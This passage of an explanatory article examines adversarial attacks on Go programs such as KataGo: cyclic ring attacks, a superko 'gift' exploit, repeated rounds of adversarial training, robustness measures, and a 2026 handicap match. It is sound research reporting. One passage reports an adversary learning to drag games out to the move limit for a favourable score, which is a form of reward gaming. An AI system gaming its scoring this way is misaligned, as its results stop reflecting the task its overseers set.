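The researchers then had both networks play the adversary from positions in these games where a ring had already begun to form. In 720 games against each network, the adversary beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. The change in design clearly helped against this adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, but an adversary trained against the mixed network might have done much better.

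In a more demanding test, described in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced the convolutional body of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer that divides the board into two-by-two patches. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers. They trained the new program from scratch through self-play for 563 V100-days, using no games by convolutional programs.

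With 32,768 visits a move, its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3,877). With 65,536 visits, it was 3,974. *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack project's website, describes three games that a 65,536-visit version played against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. It lost the first game against Li after going wrong in a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier programs, and Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch.

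The transformer was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Without further training, the adversary trained to beat KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This extra training took 409 V100-days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer. The adversary still won by capturing rings, and Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack played by hand.

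The retrained adversary also did well against a small convolutional program that the researchers had trained the same way to serve as a control, so the weakness it had found was not specific to transformers.

These results show that the mistake isn't limited to convolutional networks. Convolutions may still contribute to it in KataGo, because two designs can learn the same shortcut for different reasons. A transformer still has to work out which stones are connected and whether the opponent can capture them. There were also signs that using a transformer helped modestly, since the convolutional control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength during training than the transformer did.

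Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few extra layers would make the transformer judge rings correctly, but they leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would. The transformer still failed on small boards, where it should do better if the problem were that 16 layers are too few to take in a large ring. The retrained adversary could beat it on 13-by-13 boards, and the transformer misjudged a ring that the researchers constructed on an 11-by-11 board, even with 512 visits. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but a change of design alone can't be relied on to remove the error.

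### Why doesn't self-play correct it?

If the network rates a ring as safe during self-play when the opponent can capture it, the side that owns the ring doesn't defend it. The other side uses the same evaluation, so it plays elsewhere instead of attacking. Because the capture that would reveal the mistake rarely happens, the error seldom changes who wins, and the network has almost nothing to learn from.

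Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely remaining cause after their transformer experiment. They suggest that a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and get stuck. They argue partly by elimination, and *Beyond the Board* adds another possible cause, the strategic dynamics of Go itself. Other results give more direct evidence about whether the training data are responsible.

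A small convolutional network that trains on ring positions can learn enough about them to beat a far larger one that doesn't. The adversary's network is convolutional, like KataGo's, but has about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million in the KataGo network it attacked. Wang and colleagues found that its predictions during ring games were less confident than KataGo's and changed much more slowly. The adversary may still misjudge some rings, which could be one reason it sometimes fails to capture them.

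KataGo's later training also suggests that ring-shaped groups had been rare in its self-play games. After the attack became public, Wu arranged for a few tenths of a percent of self-play games to start with a ring already on the board. Wu reported that within two months the network's judgments had changed dramatically in many of these positions, though some kinds of ring were harder to learn than others. If such positions had been anywhere near that common before, KataGo would probably have started learning them already.

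Training longer with ordinary self-play doesn't seem to help. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer and the convolutional control at many points during training. Both became vulnerable to the original adversary early on, and stronger versions tended to lose to it more often. This fits the earlier finding that weak networks sometimes avoid the attack by accident because they make many unnecessary defensive moves.

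Ju and colleagues tested a convolutional network that had learned from human games, and it misjudged rings too, so self-play isn't necessary for the error. Endangered rings are also rare in human games. According to Wu, a notable case turns up in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. Both kinds of training have too few examples, and self-play adds a reason why the shortage can persist over many millions of games.

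### When does self-play lead to perfect play?

Such a large gap is surprising after so much self-play, because idealised versions of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play. The classic example is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In every round, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's average play so far. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' averages approach unexploitable play.

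Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A player who responds only to the opponent's latest choice cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. If both players instead respond to the whole history of play, each option's share of that history approaches one third.

The general reason takes a few lines. Suppose two players meet over many rounds and change their strategies as they learn. Let ε<sub>1</sub> be the extra amount per round that the first player could have scored by using the best single strategy throughout, and let ε<sub>2</sub> be the same quantity for the second player. Write *ū* for the first player's average score and π̄ for its average strategy, which picks one of its past strategies at random before each game. Then

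$$\min_{\sigma}u(\bar\pi,\sigma)=\bar u-\varepsilon_2\ \ge\ v^{*}-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$$

The equality holds because ε<sub>2</sub> is defined as the most a single opposing strategy could have gained. The inequality holds because perfect play would have earned the first player at least *v*\* a round, and the first player fell short of its best alternative by only ε<sub>1</sub>. The average strategy's exploitability is therefore at most ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>. If both players learn until no alternative would have done noticeably better, no opponent can exploit their average strategies by much.

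However, "no alternative" covers every possible strategy, including ones neither player has tried. Training only moves KataGo towards the play its own search rates best. The cyclic attack would have beaten KataGo in nearly every game, so ε<sub>2</sub> was large, but the training games did not show this because neither side played that way.

Real training departs from the theory in other ways too. The guarantee covers an average over all past strategies, whereas people download and play against a single network. KataGo also learns from a window of recent games. For the network that Wang and colleagues attacked, Tseng and colleagues report that the window held 68 million of the 2.9 billion rows of data. Strategies that are no longer used eventually leave the window, and the network may lose the ability to counter them. The theory also lets a player choose the right move in each position separately,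 while a neural network has to generalise from the positions it has seen.

### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

Even with enough exploration, self-play can fail in a non-transitive game. Wang and colleagues cite Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) for this point. Balduzzi and colleagues divide the result of strategy *v* against strategy *w* into two parts:

$$\varphi(v,w)=\big[f(v)-f(w)\big]+c(v,w)$$

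Here *f(v)* is the average result of *v* against the whole population, which works like a rating. The second part, *c(v, w)*, is whatever the ratings don't capture, and it averages to zero for each strategy. If *c* is always zero, a new version that beats the previous one has also improved against every other strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the three options are equally common, *f* is zero for all of them and *c* accounts for every result. A learner can then keep beating its latest version without making any progress.

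KataGo doesn't seem to have cycled in this way. Its networks grew steadily stronger over the years, both against one another and compared with humans. KataGo, human amateurs and the adversary do form a cycle, but KataGo never faced it in self-play because none of its opponents there played like the adversary.

The "spinning top" conjecture of Czarnecki and colleagues says that cycles become rare as skill rises, which gave some reason to expect contests involving a very strong program to be largely transitive. The cycle around KataGo is a clear counterexample if skill is measured by rating.

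Czarnecki and colleagues measured skill differently in their experiments. They found the optimal mixture of strategies in a population, set aside its strategies as the top layer, and repeated the procedure on the rest. In a population of only KataGo, an amateur who doesn't know the attack, and the adversary, each player nearly always beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the optimal mixture contains all three. By this measure the adversary belongs in the top layer alongside KataGo, and that layer is surprisingly wide.

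The conjecture could still hold close to perfect play, against which, by definition, no strategy can gain an advantage. But a program can be much stronger than any human and still be far from perfect. Results among strong programs can also be transitive, as the conjecture predicts, while the programs share a weakness to a strategy that none of them uses.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that a learner is certain to reach a higher layer if it finds a strategy that beats every member of a complete layer. Self-play requires less, because the learner only has to beat itself. DeepMind's league training for AlphaStar comes closer to the proof's condition by adding opponents trained to find weaknesses. Nobody appears to have trained a Go program as strong as KataGo that way from the start, which would test more directly whether self-play causes the misjudgments.

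## Can the weakness be trained away?

After the cyclic attack became public, David Wu tried to repair KataGo with adversarial training, in which a program trains on attacks, or on positions taken from them, so that it learns to resist them. From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which an attack was already under way. The share was tiny so that the repair would not weaken KataGo's normal play.

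According to Wang and colleagues, Wu chose the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples. Some showed the same ring with different numbers of liberties, and others varied the number of eyes that look false but are real. A false eye is an empty point that seems to belong to a group, but that the owner will eventually have to fill to save some of the stones around it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, Wu describes the usual shortcut, which is to treat an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The shortcut can fail for a ring because the stones on either side of the eye also connect around the rest of the ring. A ring can live with two eyes that both look false, a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon.

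The repair worked against the adversary that prompted it. Just before the repair, that adversary won all 50 of its games against KataGo's largest network at 200 visits a move. By May 2023, it won none of 400 games against the same line of networks at 1,600 visits, and only 5.9% of 2,000 games when KataGo didn't search.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against the repaired networks. After another 1,155 V100-days, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in the published game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo of 2022 fell from 97% to 56% at 4,096 visits, so it had adapted to the repaired networks rather than become better at attacking Go programs in general.

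The researchers stopped the run because of a conference deadline. The win rate was still rising, but each gain took much more computing than it had against the unrepaired program. They thought much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical.

### Three measures of robustness

A low win rate for one adversary doesn't show that a repair has worked, since another adversary may do better. Tseng and colleagues, who tested the later repairs, proposed three measures of robustness that don't depend on a particular attack.

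*Human robustness* concerns blunders that a person would avoid. The definition uses an imaginary observer who knows everything about the game and can hand any of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if the observer can find no decision that the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally make substantially better. The observer picks the decision because a human who had to pick it would need to know the program's blind spots in advance or play better than the program throughout. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky saves, such as those that beginners make with needless defensive moves.

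None of the repaired programs in the study meets this standard. In the usual cyclic attack, an amateur who took over in time could capture the small group inside the ring.

*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of producing a successful attacker. For a victim π and a chosen probability *p*, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\big\{\,C(T)\;:\;\Pr(\pi_T\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\,\big\}$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of possible ways to train an attacker, *C(T)* is the computing that method *T* needs, and π<sub>T</sub> is the adversary it produces, which may use no more computing per move than the victim. With *p* = 0.5, the measure is the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least half its games. Nobody can try every method, so a successful attack only sets an upper limit on robustness. Training the adversary that won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network took 13%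 as much computing as training that network, including all the adversary's earlier training. For *p* = 0.53, the network's robustness is therefore at most 13% of the computing used to train it.

For *p* = 0.5, the figure cannot exceed 100%, because anyone could repeat the victim's training and produce an opponent that wins half the time. The measure is useful only when the attacker has gray-box access, because an attacker who could copy the victim's weights would win half the games without finding any weakness.

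*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which the victim's results against the adversary improve as the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself with fixed search. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim is poor at correcting the mistakes the adversary exploits. Tseng and colleagues describe this as the most speculative of the three measures.

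### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. By then Go players had found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu had added them to its training, raising the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. Going by the amount of training data since the first repair, the two networks had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. Both were superhuman with about 64 or more visits a move.

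To encourage a new kind of attack, the researchers started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on capturing rings. It learned to win 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using 6% as much training compute as its victim. It wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones and then using a rule against repetition to stop KataGo from taking one back.

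The *superko* rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Without a rule like this, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. The diagram shows how the rule traps KataGo by following three neighbouring points through the exchange. KataGo's stones are X, the adversary's are O, and the surrounding stones stay the same.

```
Before the gift          . X .
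KataGo adds a stone      X X .
The adversary captures   . . O
KataGo would recapture   . X .
```

The last row is identical to the first, so KataGo may not make the final move. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that one of its dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game. A human player would not have offered the gift. In the diagram, KataGo could have connected its stone safely by playing on the right-hand point.

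The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. Even without superko, the gift would not help KataGo. But superko almost never affects who wins, and the same shape is common in ordinary games where a different order of moves makes it harmless. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when the superko setting changes. It has probably learned from the common case that the shape is safe.

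The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. A modest amount of extra search finds the danger because it is only two or three moves away, whereas the danger from a ring can be much further ahead. Pelrine reproduced the gift attack by hand against KataGo without search, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that part of the board thoroughly enough to find the consequences, and Pelrine found this balance hard to achieve.

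Finding the attack also took some supervision. Partway through training, the adversary learned to use long series of recaptures to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the unfinished position might favour it. At one point 59% of games ended this way. The researchers began scoring these games as losses, then as worse than ordinary losses, and the stalling stopped.

### A larger ring

KataGo's weakness to rings had not gone away either. Tseng and colleagues spent several more months training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, switching to newer versions of KataGo as they came out. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built the same shape inside the ring nearly every time. The researchers suspected that adversarial training had left fewer attacks that worked, so the adversary had to be more precise. Pelrine needed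 more than twenty attempts to win with this version of the attack by hand, even with KataGo at only 512 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary was winning none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from 91%, and the ring adversary was winning 3% at 4,096 visits, down from 65%.

Tseng and colleagues again started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, and needed only 293 more V100-days of training to beat the May 2024 network. The new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It builds a longer and larger ring than its predecessors. Its win rate had not levelled off when they stopped training.

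The larger ring also worked against the December 2023 network, which had never trained on it. The new adversary won 35% of games against this network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%. The new adversary also needed only about a quarter as much additional training. Pelrine copied the method by hand and beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The earlier adversary's dependence on one precise shape was therefore poor evidence of how well KataGo had been repaired. That adversary's training had probably just converged on an attack that was hard to carry out and hard to improve.

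### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's repairs came months apart and used a very small share of its training games. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive method called iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original adversary as its opponent. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until the victim stopped improving, then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

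During its turn to train, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In games against the adversary, it learned only from its own moves, so those games supplied about a tenth of the data it used to learn which moves to play. In preliminary tests, reducing self-play to 80% or less of the data often weakened the victim's normal play, while raising it to 95% or more made the victim slower to learn a defence. The method needs no Go expert to choose positions, because the victim meets the attack in full games.

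The victim learned each defence quickly. With 256 visits a move, it soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100%, though, and it stayed vulnerable when it hardly searched. *Beyond the Board* reports that it also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, including the original one. Tseng and colleagues think this is partly because the training window was large enough to hold games from every previous round, so the victim kept practising its old defences.

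After the victim's ninth round of training, the researchers trained a final adversary against it. This adversary won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. Its total training used 26% as much computing as the victim's, where the victim's total includes training every adversary it had practised against.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the group inside them. One adversary tended to use a very large inner group, while others used small ones or set up fights in which the two sides took turns capturing single stones. The last built a compact diamond. A person who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop all of them, but training the victim against one variation gave it little protection against the next.

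An outside attacker would not have gone through all nine rounds, so the researchers also tested the final victim against a fresh adversary. They trained it from the early version that had not yet settled on rings, without access to the intermediate victims. The new adversary also learned to capture rings, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim.

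The fresh adversary exploits a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. The opponent normally can't cut the pairs apart, because if it plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring that includes several of these joints, then surrounds the ring while leaving many of the adversary's own stones open to capture. When the adversary threatens to cut a joint, the victim should capture one of those stones. Instead it makes the normal connecting move, which lets the adversary capture the whole ring on the next turn.

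With 4,096 visits, the victim lost only 4% of its games to this adversary. A second fresh adversary, which started from the finished version of the original, had almost the same results, winning 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made a real difference. They also gave the final victim some protection against an attack it had not been trained against. The adversary that relied on one precise shape, trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against the final victim.

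Both fresh adversaries had stopped improving by the end of their training, but this doesn't mean the victim is safe at high levels of search. The original adversary had also seemed stuck before it suddenly began to win. The last adversary from the nine rounds shows that the final victim still has weaknesses at 65,536 visits, whether or not a fresh adversary would find them.

The repairs made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network beats the final victim in 66% of games, a difference of about 107 Elo points. The final victim is still far stronger than any human.

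The table lists the results that Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues obtained against repaired programs. The last column gives each adversary's total training, including that of the versions it started from.

| Victim | Adversary | Win rate at lower search | Win rate at higher search | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained original | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
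| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 | falls sharply above 1,024 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with one precise inner shape | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Fresh adversary, bamboo joints | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
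| Final victim of the nine rounds | Second fresh adversary | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

The adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than victims playing at 512, but this extra search doesn't explain their success. When Tseng and colleagues cut the gift adversary and the two fresh adversaries to 64 visits, each still won at least 55% of its games.

### Known attacks and new ones

Teaching a program to resist a known attack takes much less compute than finding the attack. Over the nine rounds, the victims needed 282 V100-days in total and the adversaries 5,114, about eighteen times as much. The imbalance was greatest in the fourth round, when the victim took 8 V100-days to learn to beat its latest opponent and the next adversary took 1,195. The researchers estimate that a better choice of practice opponents would have saved about 420 of that adversary's V100-days.

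These computing requirements would favour the defender if each repair also protected against most future attacks. But the attacker needs only one weakness that the repairs have missed, and so far the researchers have found one each time. They conclude that the balance favours attackers, but their results don't show that it always will. They ran out of computing power after nine rounds, and new attacks on the final victim were already much less effective when it searched deeply.

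In the interview published by Go Magic, Wu attributes the long list of weaknesses to a combinatorial explosion. Even without rings, a race to capture can vary in the number of liberties on each side, how many of them the groups share, the size of any eyes, and whether two, three or four groups are involved. Adding examples by hand has corrected the vast majority of the positions that KataGo used to misjudge, but some combination with a large enough ring will still defeat it. Wu says that people, by contrast, can often understand the idea after a few examples, and he regards the underlying research problem as unsolved.

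### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues still think that training a Go program on enough different attacks may protect it fully. Finding those attacks takes a lot of computation, so they suggest looking for more efficient methods. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations inside the network directly instead of searching for a whole game that triggers a mistake. This might expose the program to many more kinds of error for the same amount of computation, provided that the artificial errors resemble those a real opponent can cause.

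Another approach replaces ordinary self-play with training designed to find weaknesses from the start. *Policy-space response oracles*, for example, keep a population of strategies and repeatedly add an approximate best response to a mixture of the existing ones. AlphaStar's league training also uses a population. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, instead uses a learning rule designed to approach unexploitable play. Wang and colleagues note that Stratego's tree of possible games is far larger than Go's, so size alone should not rule out such methods for Go. They also warn that population methods may need more computing than self-play. It is unknown whether any of these methods would discover the cyclic attack on its own.

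The third proposal, from Tseng and colleagues, is to have the victim keep learning while the adversary is still looking for a weakness, so that a strategy that has begun to work may soon stop working. Every adversary described so far trained against victims that did not learn from the games they lost.

Between August and December 2023, one adversary trained against a succession of new KataGo networks and kept beating them, but those networks were not training on its games. In February 2024, Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate collapsed within three months. A victim that trained continuously on its own losses could presumably respond much sooner.

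A program would still need a lot of practice to learn a defence. After the first repair, KataGo went through several hundred million training steps before the original adversary's win rate fell sharply. The victims in the nine rounds learned faster, but still took at least 8 V100-days for each defence. With present methods, a program is unlikely to learn enough from one lost game to win the next. An attacker who can download a copy of the program could also develop the attack in private against a frozen version, and the public version would start learning to counter it only after it began to lose.

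### KataGo's 2026 transformer networks

The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are now well out of date. In May 2024, KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, but the researchers didn't test it because their modified software couldn't run it without further engineering. According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, work on blind spots continued through 2025, but one privately tuned network that is popular with competitive users might not include the latest corrections.

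The biggest change was KataGo's move to transformers in 2026. On 29 July, the project released its first official version to support them, describing the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all their predecessors. It uploaded the first transformer to its main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to the new networks. On 15 September, it reported that training was fast and healthy, but that problems in the process were probably still holding the transformers back.

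There appears to be no published test of these networks against cyclic positions or against an adversary trained to beat them. KataGo's public log contains no mention of rings. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a commercial game-review service, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights since the switch, but gives no figures and doesn't mention rings either.

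The vision transformer of 2024 lost to the cyclic attack, but it had trained only briefly and without any specially chosen ring positions. KataGo's main run has included such positions since 2022, so the new transformers may judge familiar rings well. Testing them on unfamiliar rings would require training a new adversary against them, as researchers did for the networks of 2023 and 2024.

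## Is a program that an amateur can beat still superhuman?

People disagree about whether to call KataGo superhuman when players who know the cyclic attack can beat it. The argument started in February 2023 under a forum post that originally described Go as "unsolved". Readers objected that a game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full-sized board. The writer had used "solved" loosely to mean that programs play better than people, and changed the title to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The new title rests on a simpler argument, that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players beat it.

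One commenter found this framing misleading too, because people were winning with a strategy that a computer had found at considerable expense. The writer replied that anyone preparing to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and play any refutation it found. The writer argued that the win would still belong to the player, because the match score doesn't record where an idea came from. The commenter answered that the adversary's training was more like querying a simulator of Carlsen millions of times, and that it was then "pretty borderline" whether the player had beaten Carlsen.

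Pelrine's wins are real, but they don't show that KataGo is worse than people at resisting this kind of attack. Nobody has run the same test on a person, because it would require copying a professional, freezing the copy and training an attacker against it. A professional would also probably change tactics after losing the same way once or twice, whereas a frozen program can keep losing to the same attack.

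### Average case and worst case

The two sides are measuring different things: one is judging KataGo by its average results and the other by its worst case. Suppose that a share *q* of KataGo's opponents use the cyclic attack, that KataGo scores *a* against the others, and that it scores *b* against the attackers. Then

$$\text{average score}=(1-q)\,a+q\,b,\qquad \text{worst-case score}\le\min(a,b)$$

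The ratings that Wang and colleagues estimated put KataGo 655 points above the best human, which predicts a score of about 97.7% against that player. The original adversary left the unrepaired KataGo with about 3%. If every opponent who doesn't use the attack is as good as the best human, these figures give the following results:

| Share of opponents using the attack | KataGo's average score | Rating lead implied by that score | Score against the attack |
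|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 655 | 3% |
| 1% | 96.8% | 590 | 3% |
| 10% | 88.3% | 350 | 3% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 3 | 3% |

If one opponent in a hundred uses the attack, KataGo still looks far better than any human. About half of its opponents would have to use the attack before its average performance fell to the level of the best human. The last column is the same in every row because the weakness exists whether or not anyone uses it.

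A program's average performance is the better guide for someone who wants to study with KataGo or predict its result against a player who hasn't prepared for it. Its worst-case performance matters more when opponents can study the program in advance and have a reason to win. An attack can spread quickly once someone publishes instructions, so an average measured before then may soon be out of date.

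A single rating can't describe the adversary either. Its 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo. In the comments under the post, a member of the team that trained it makes a similar calculation from its 3.5% score against ELF OpenGo. A player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, which was then in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so the adversary's score against it suggests at least the level of a top professional. But the adversary loses to the team member, who is a weak amateur.

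KataGo is superhuman on average, but the versions that researchers have attacked are not superhuman in the worst case. They also fail the test of human robustness that Tseng and colleagues proposed, because they make blunders that an ordinary player would avoid. In *go lives*, an August 2026 interview by the game designer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse calls KataGo "100% superhuman", presumably referring to ordinary games.

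### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Morse was discussing a match that KataGo had just lost to Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won two games to one in Seoul in July 2026, playing Black with a two-stone handicap. KataGo also received only half a point for playing White, instead of the usual 7.5. Morse estimates that these terms were worth about 18 points at the start of the game.

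The other conditions also favoured Shin. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an account of the first game by the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and could not search during Shin's turns. Morse adds that KataGo played with some of its handicap features turned down. These features make it play more aggressively, as if its opponent searched less deeply than it does.

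Shin nevertheless started as the underdog. He told reporters that he had never beaten the program in practice with two stones, only with three. Professionals regularly play casual two-stone games online against FineArt, another top program, and Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of them. With a 10% chance in each game, Shin would have had less than a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three. His longer thinking time and KataGo's milder settings probably helped, and he is far better than an average professional.

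| Game | Date | Result | Points KataGo gained from a start of about 18.5 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | not applicable |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

Shin planned to keep as much of the early lead as he could. The plan failed in the first game when KataGo played its second stone, the third move, somewhere he hadn't expected, which he said made all his preparation worthless. He had hoped to be about 13 points ahead in the middle of the game, which he thought would carry him into the endgame. Instead he played cautiously and his lead shrank. After a slight mistake on move 90, he had to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre. The attempt failed, and he later lost a large group of his own. The rules allowed him to resign only after such a loss or when he was at least 30 points behind.

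In the second game Shin chose the "Flying Dagger", a long and complicated opening sequence that fills much of one corner. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he wanted to shrink the open part of the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. The opening went as planned, but KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and at one point Shin thought he was losing. He won after 4 hours and 50 minutes.

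The third game had little fighting. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a contest over territory in which Shin attacked from move 80 to build a large area from the top of the board into the centre. He then played safe and kept recounting the score until the end.

KataGo outscored Shin after the opening handicap even in the two games it lost, gaining about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. White receives roughly seven points for moving second in an even game, so Morse notes that the third result seems to imply that Shin could have kept an even game close without that compensation. He adds that he doesn't believe it. The margins are an imperfect measure of strength, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to avoid risk. But nothing in them suggests that Shin would have won without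 the handicap.

### Did Shin use a blind spot?

The accounts of the match describe no ring-shaped trap, and Morse explains all three results by ordinary play. The only reason to doubt this is the opening of the second game, the Flying Dagger. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the member of the attack team lists it among the older weaknesses of Go programs. Programs once misplayed it, but developers have since created countermeasures, and players can no longer use it to beat KataGo consistently.

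Shin doesn't seem to have been relying on the old mistakes. According to Morse, he had memorised the correct moves by studying with KataGo. KataGo entered the sequence because it is very hard to play correctly without preparation, and the program doesn't account for an opponent who has memorised it. If Morse is right, KataGo misjudged how hard Shin would find the corner, not who was winning there. Shin exploited this limitation, but it only helped him protect a lead he already had.

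Morse also thinks that Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was its judgment of which resulting positions were good. This is one teacher's opinion, but it fits what researchers found about the cyclic attack, which works because KataGo judges a doomed ring to be safe. The attack exploits the same judgment that is KataGo's greatest strength in ordinary positions.

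Several headlines left out the handicap. One was PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Another was 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), which calls Shin the first human to break through the "wall" of KataGo, though the newspaper's summary mentions the two stones. 강 (2026) gives the handicap in a photo caption but not in the headline, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*.

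The word "first" also needs qualifying, because Pelrine had already beaten KataGo unofficially without a handicap in his favour. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, although with two stones.

The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year against the top-ranked human. Morse expects that next time KataGo may have its handicap features switched on and be able to compute during its opponent's turns. If Shin wins again, the sponsors might reduce the handicap. A yearly series would measure the gap in ordinary strength much better than three games can.

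### What did Ke Jie show?

A month after Shin's win, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles and lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described a very different way to beat a program. On a livestream reported on 20 August in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he claimed that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", making chaotic moves that the program follows along with until it loses, even if it started with nine extra stones. Ke called this a bug and said that such wins don't come from real strength. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it then.

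Much of Ke's account matches the cyclic attack. Ke said that researchers first used a weak program to beat a strong one and that people then learned to do the same, which is how the attack on KataGo developed. The nine-stone handicap also matches, since Pelrine beat KataGo after giving it nine stones. A member of the attack team reports that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have repeated this against several versions of the program.

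A person who uses the cyclic attack has to carry out a definite plan, so "playing dumb" is a poor description of the method. Moves that are merely random or strange almost never beat KataGo. The attack's moves look foolish because KataGo's evaluation, like a normal reading of the board, treats the group inside the ring as lost.

The article about the livestream describes no game that Ke played. A second account, 新浪网's *柯洁指导AI下棋实战* (2026), reports that he showed the record of a game in which Black used odd moves to capture a large group from a program playing White. It doesn't identify the program, its settings or who played Black. This second article is labeled as AI-written, and it seems to confuse the handicap. As an example of the method, it cites a Japanese player who beat a top program after *receiving* nine stones, the opposite of what Ke described. The account is worth following up,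 but it isn't good evidence of what he demonstrated.

Ke's remarks therefore show that a leading professional takes the weakness seriously, but not that the newest programs still have it. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible because several programs with similar designs misjudge rings of stones, but outsiders can't test it because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

### What a handicap reveals

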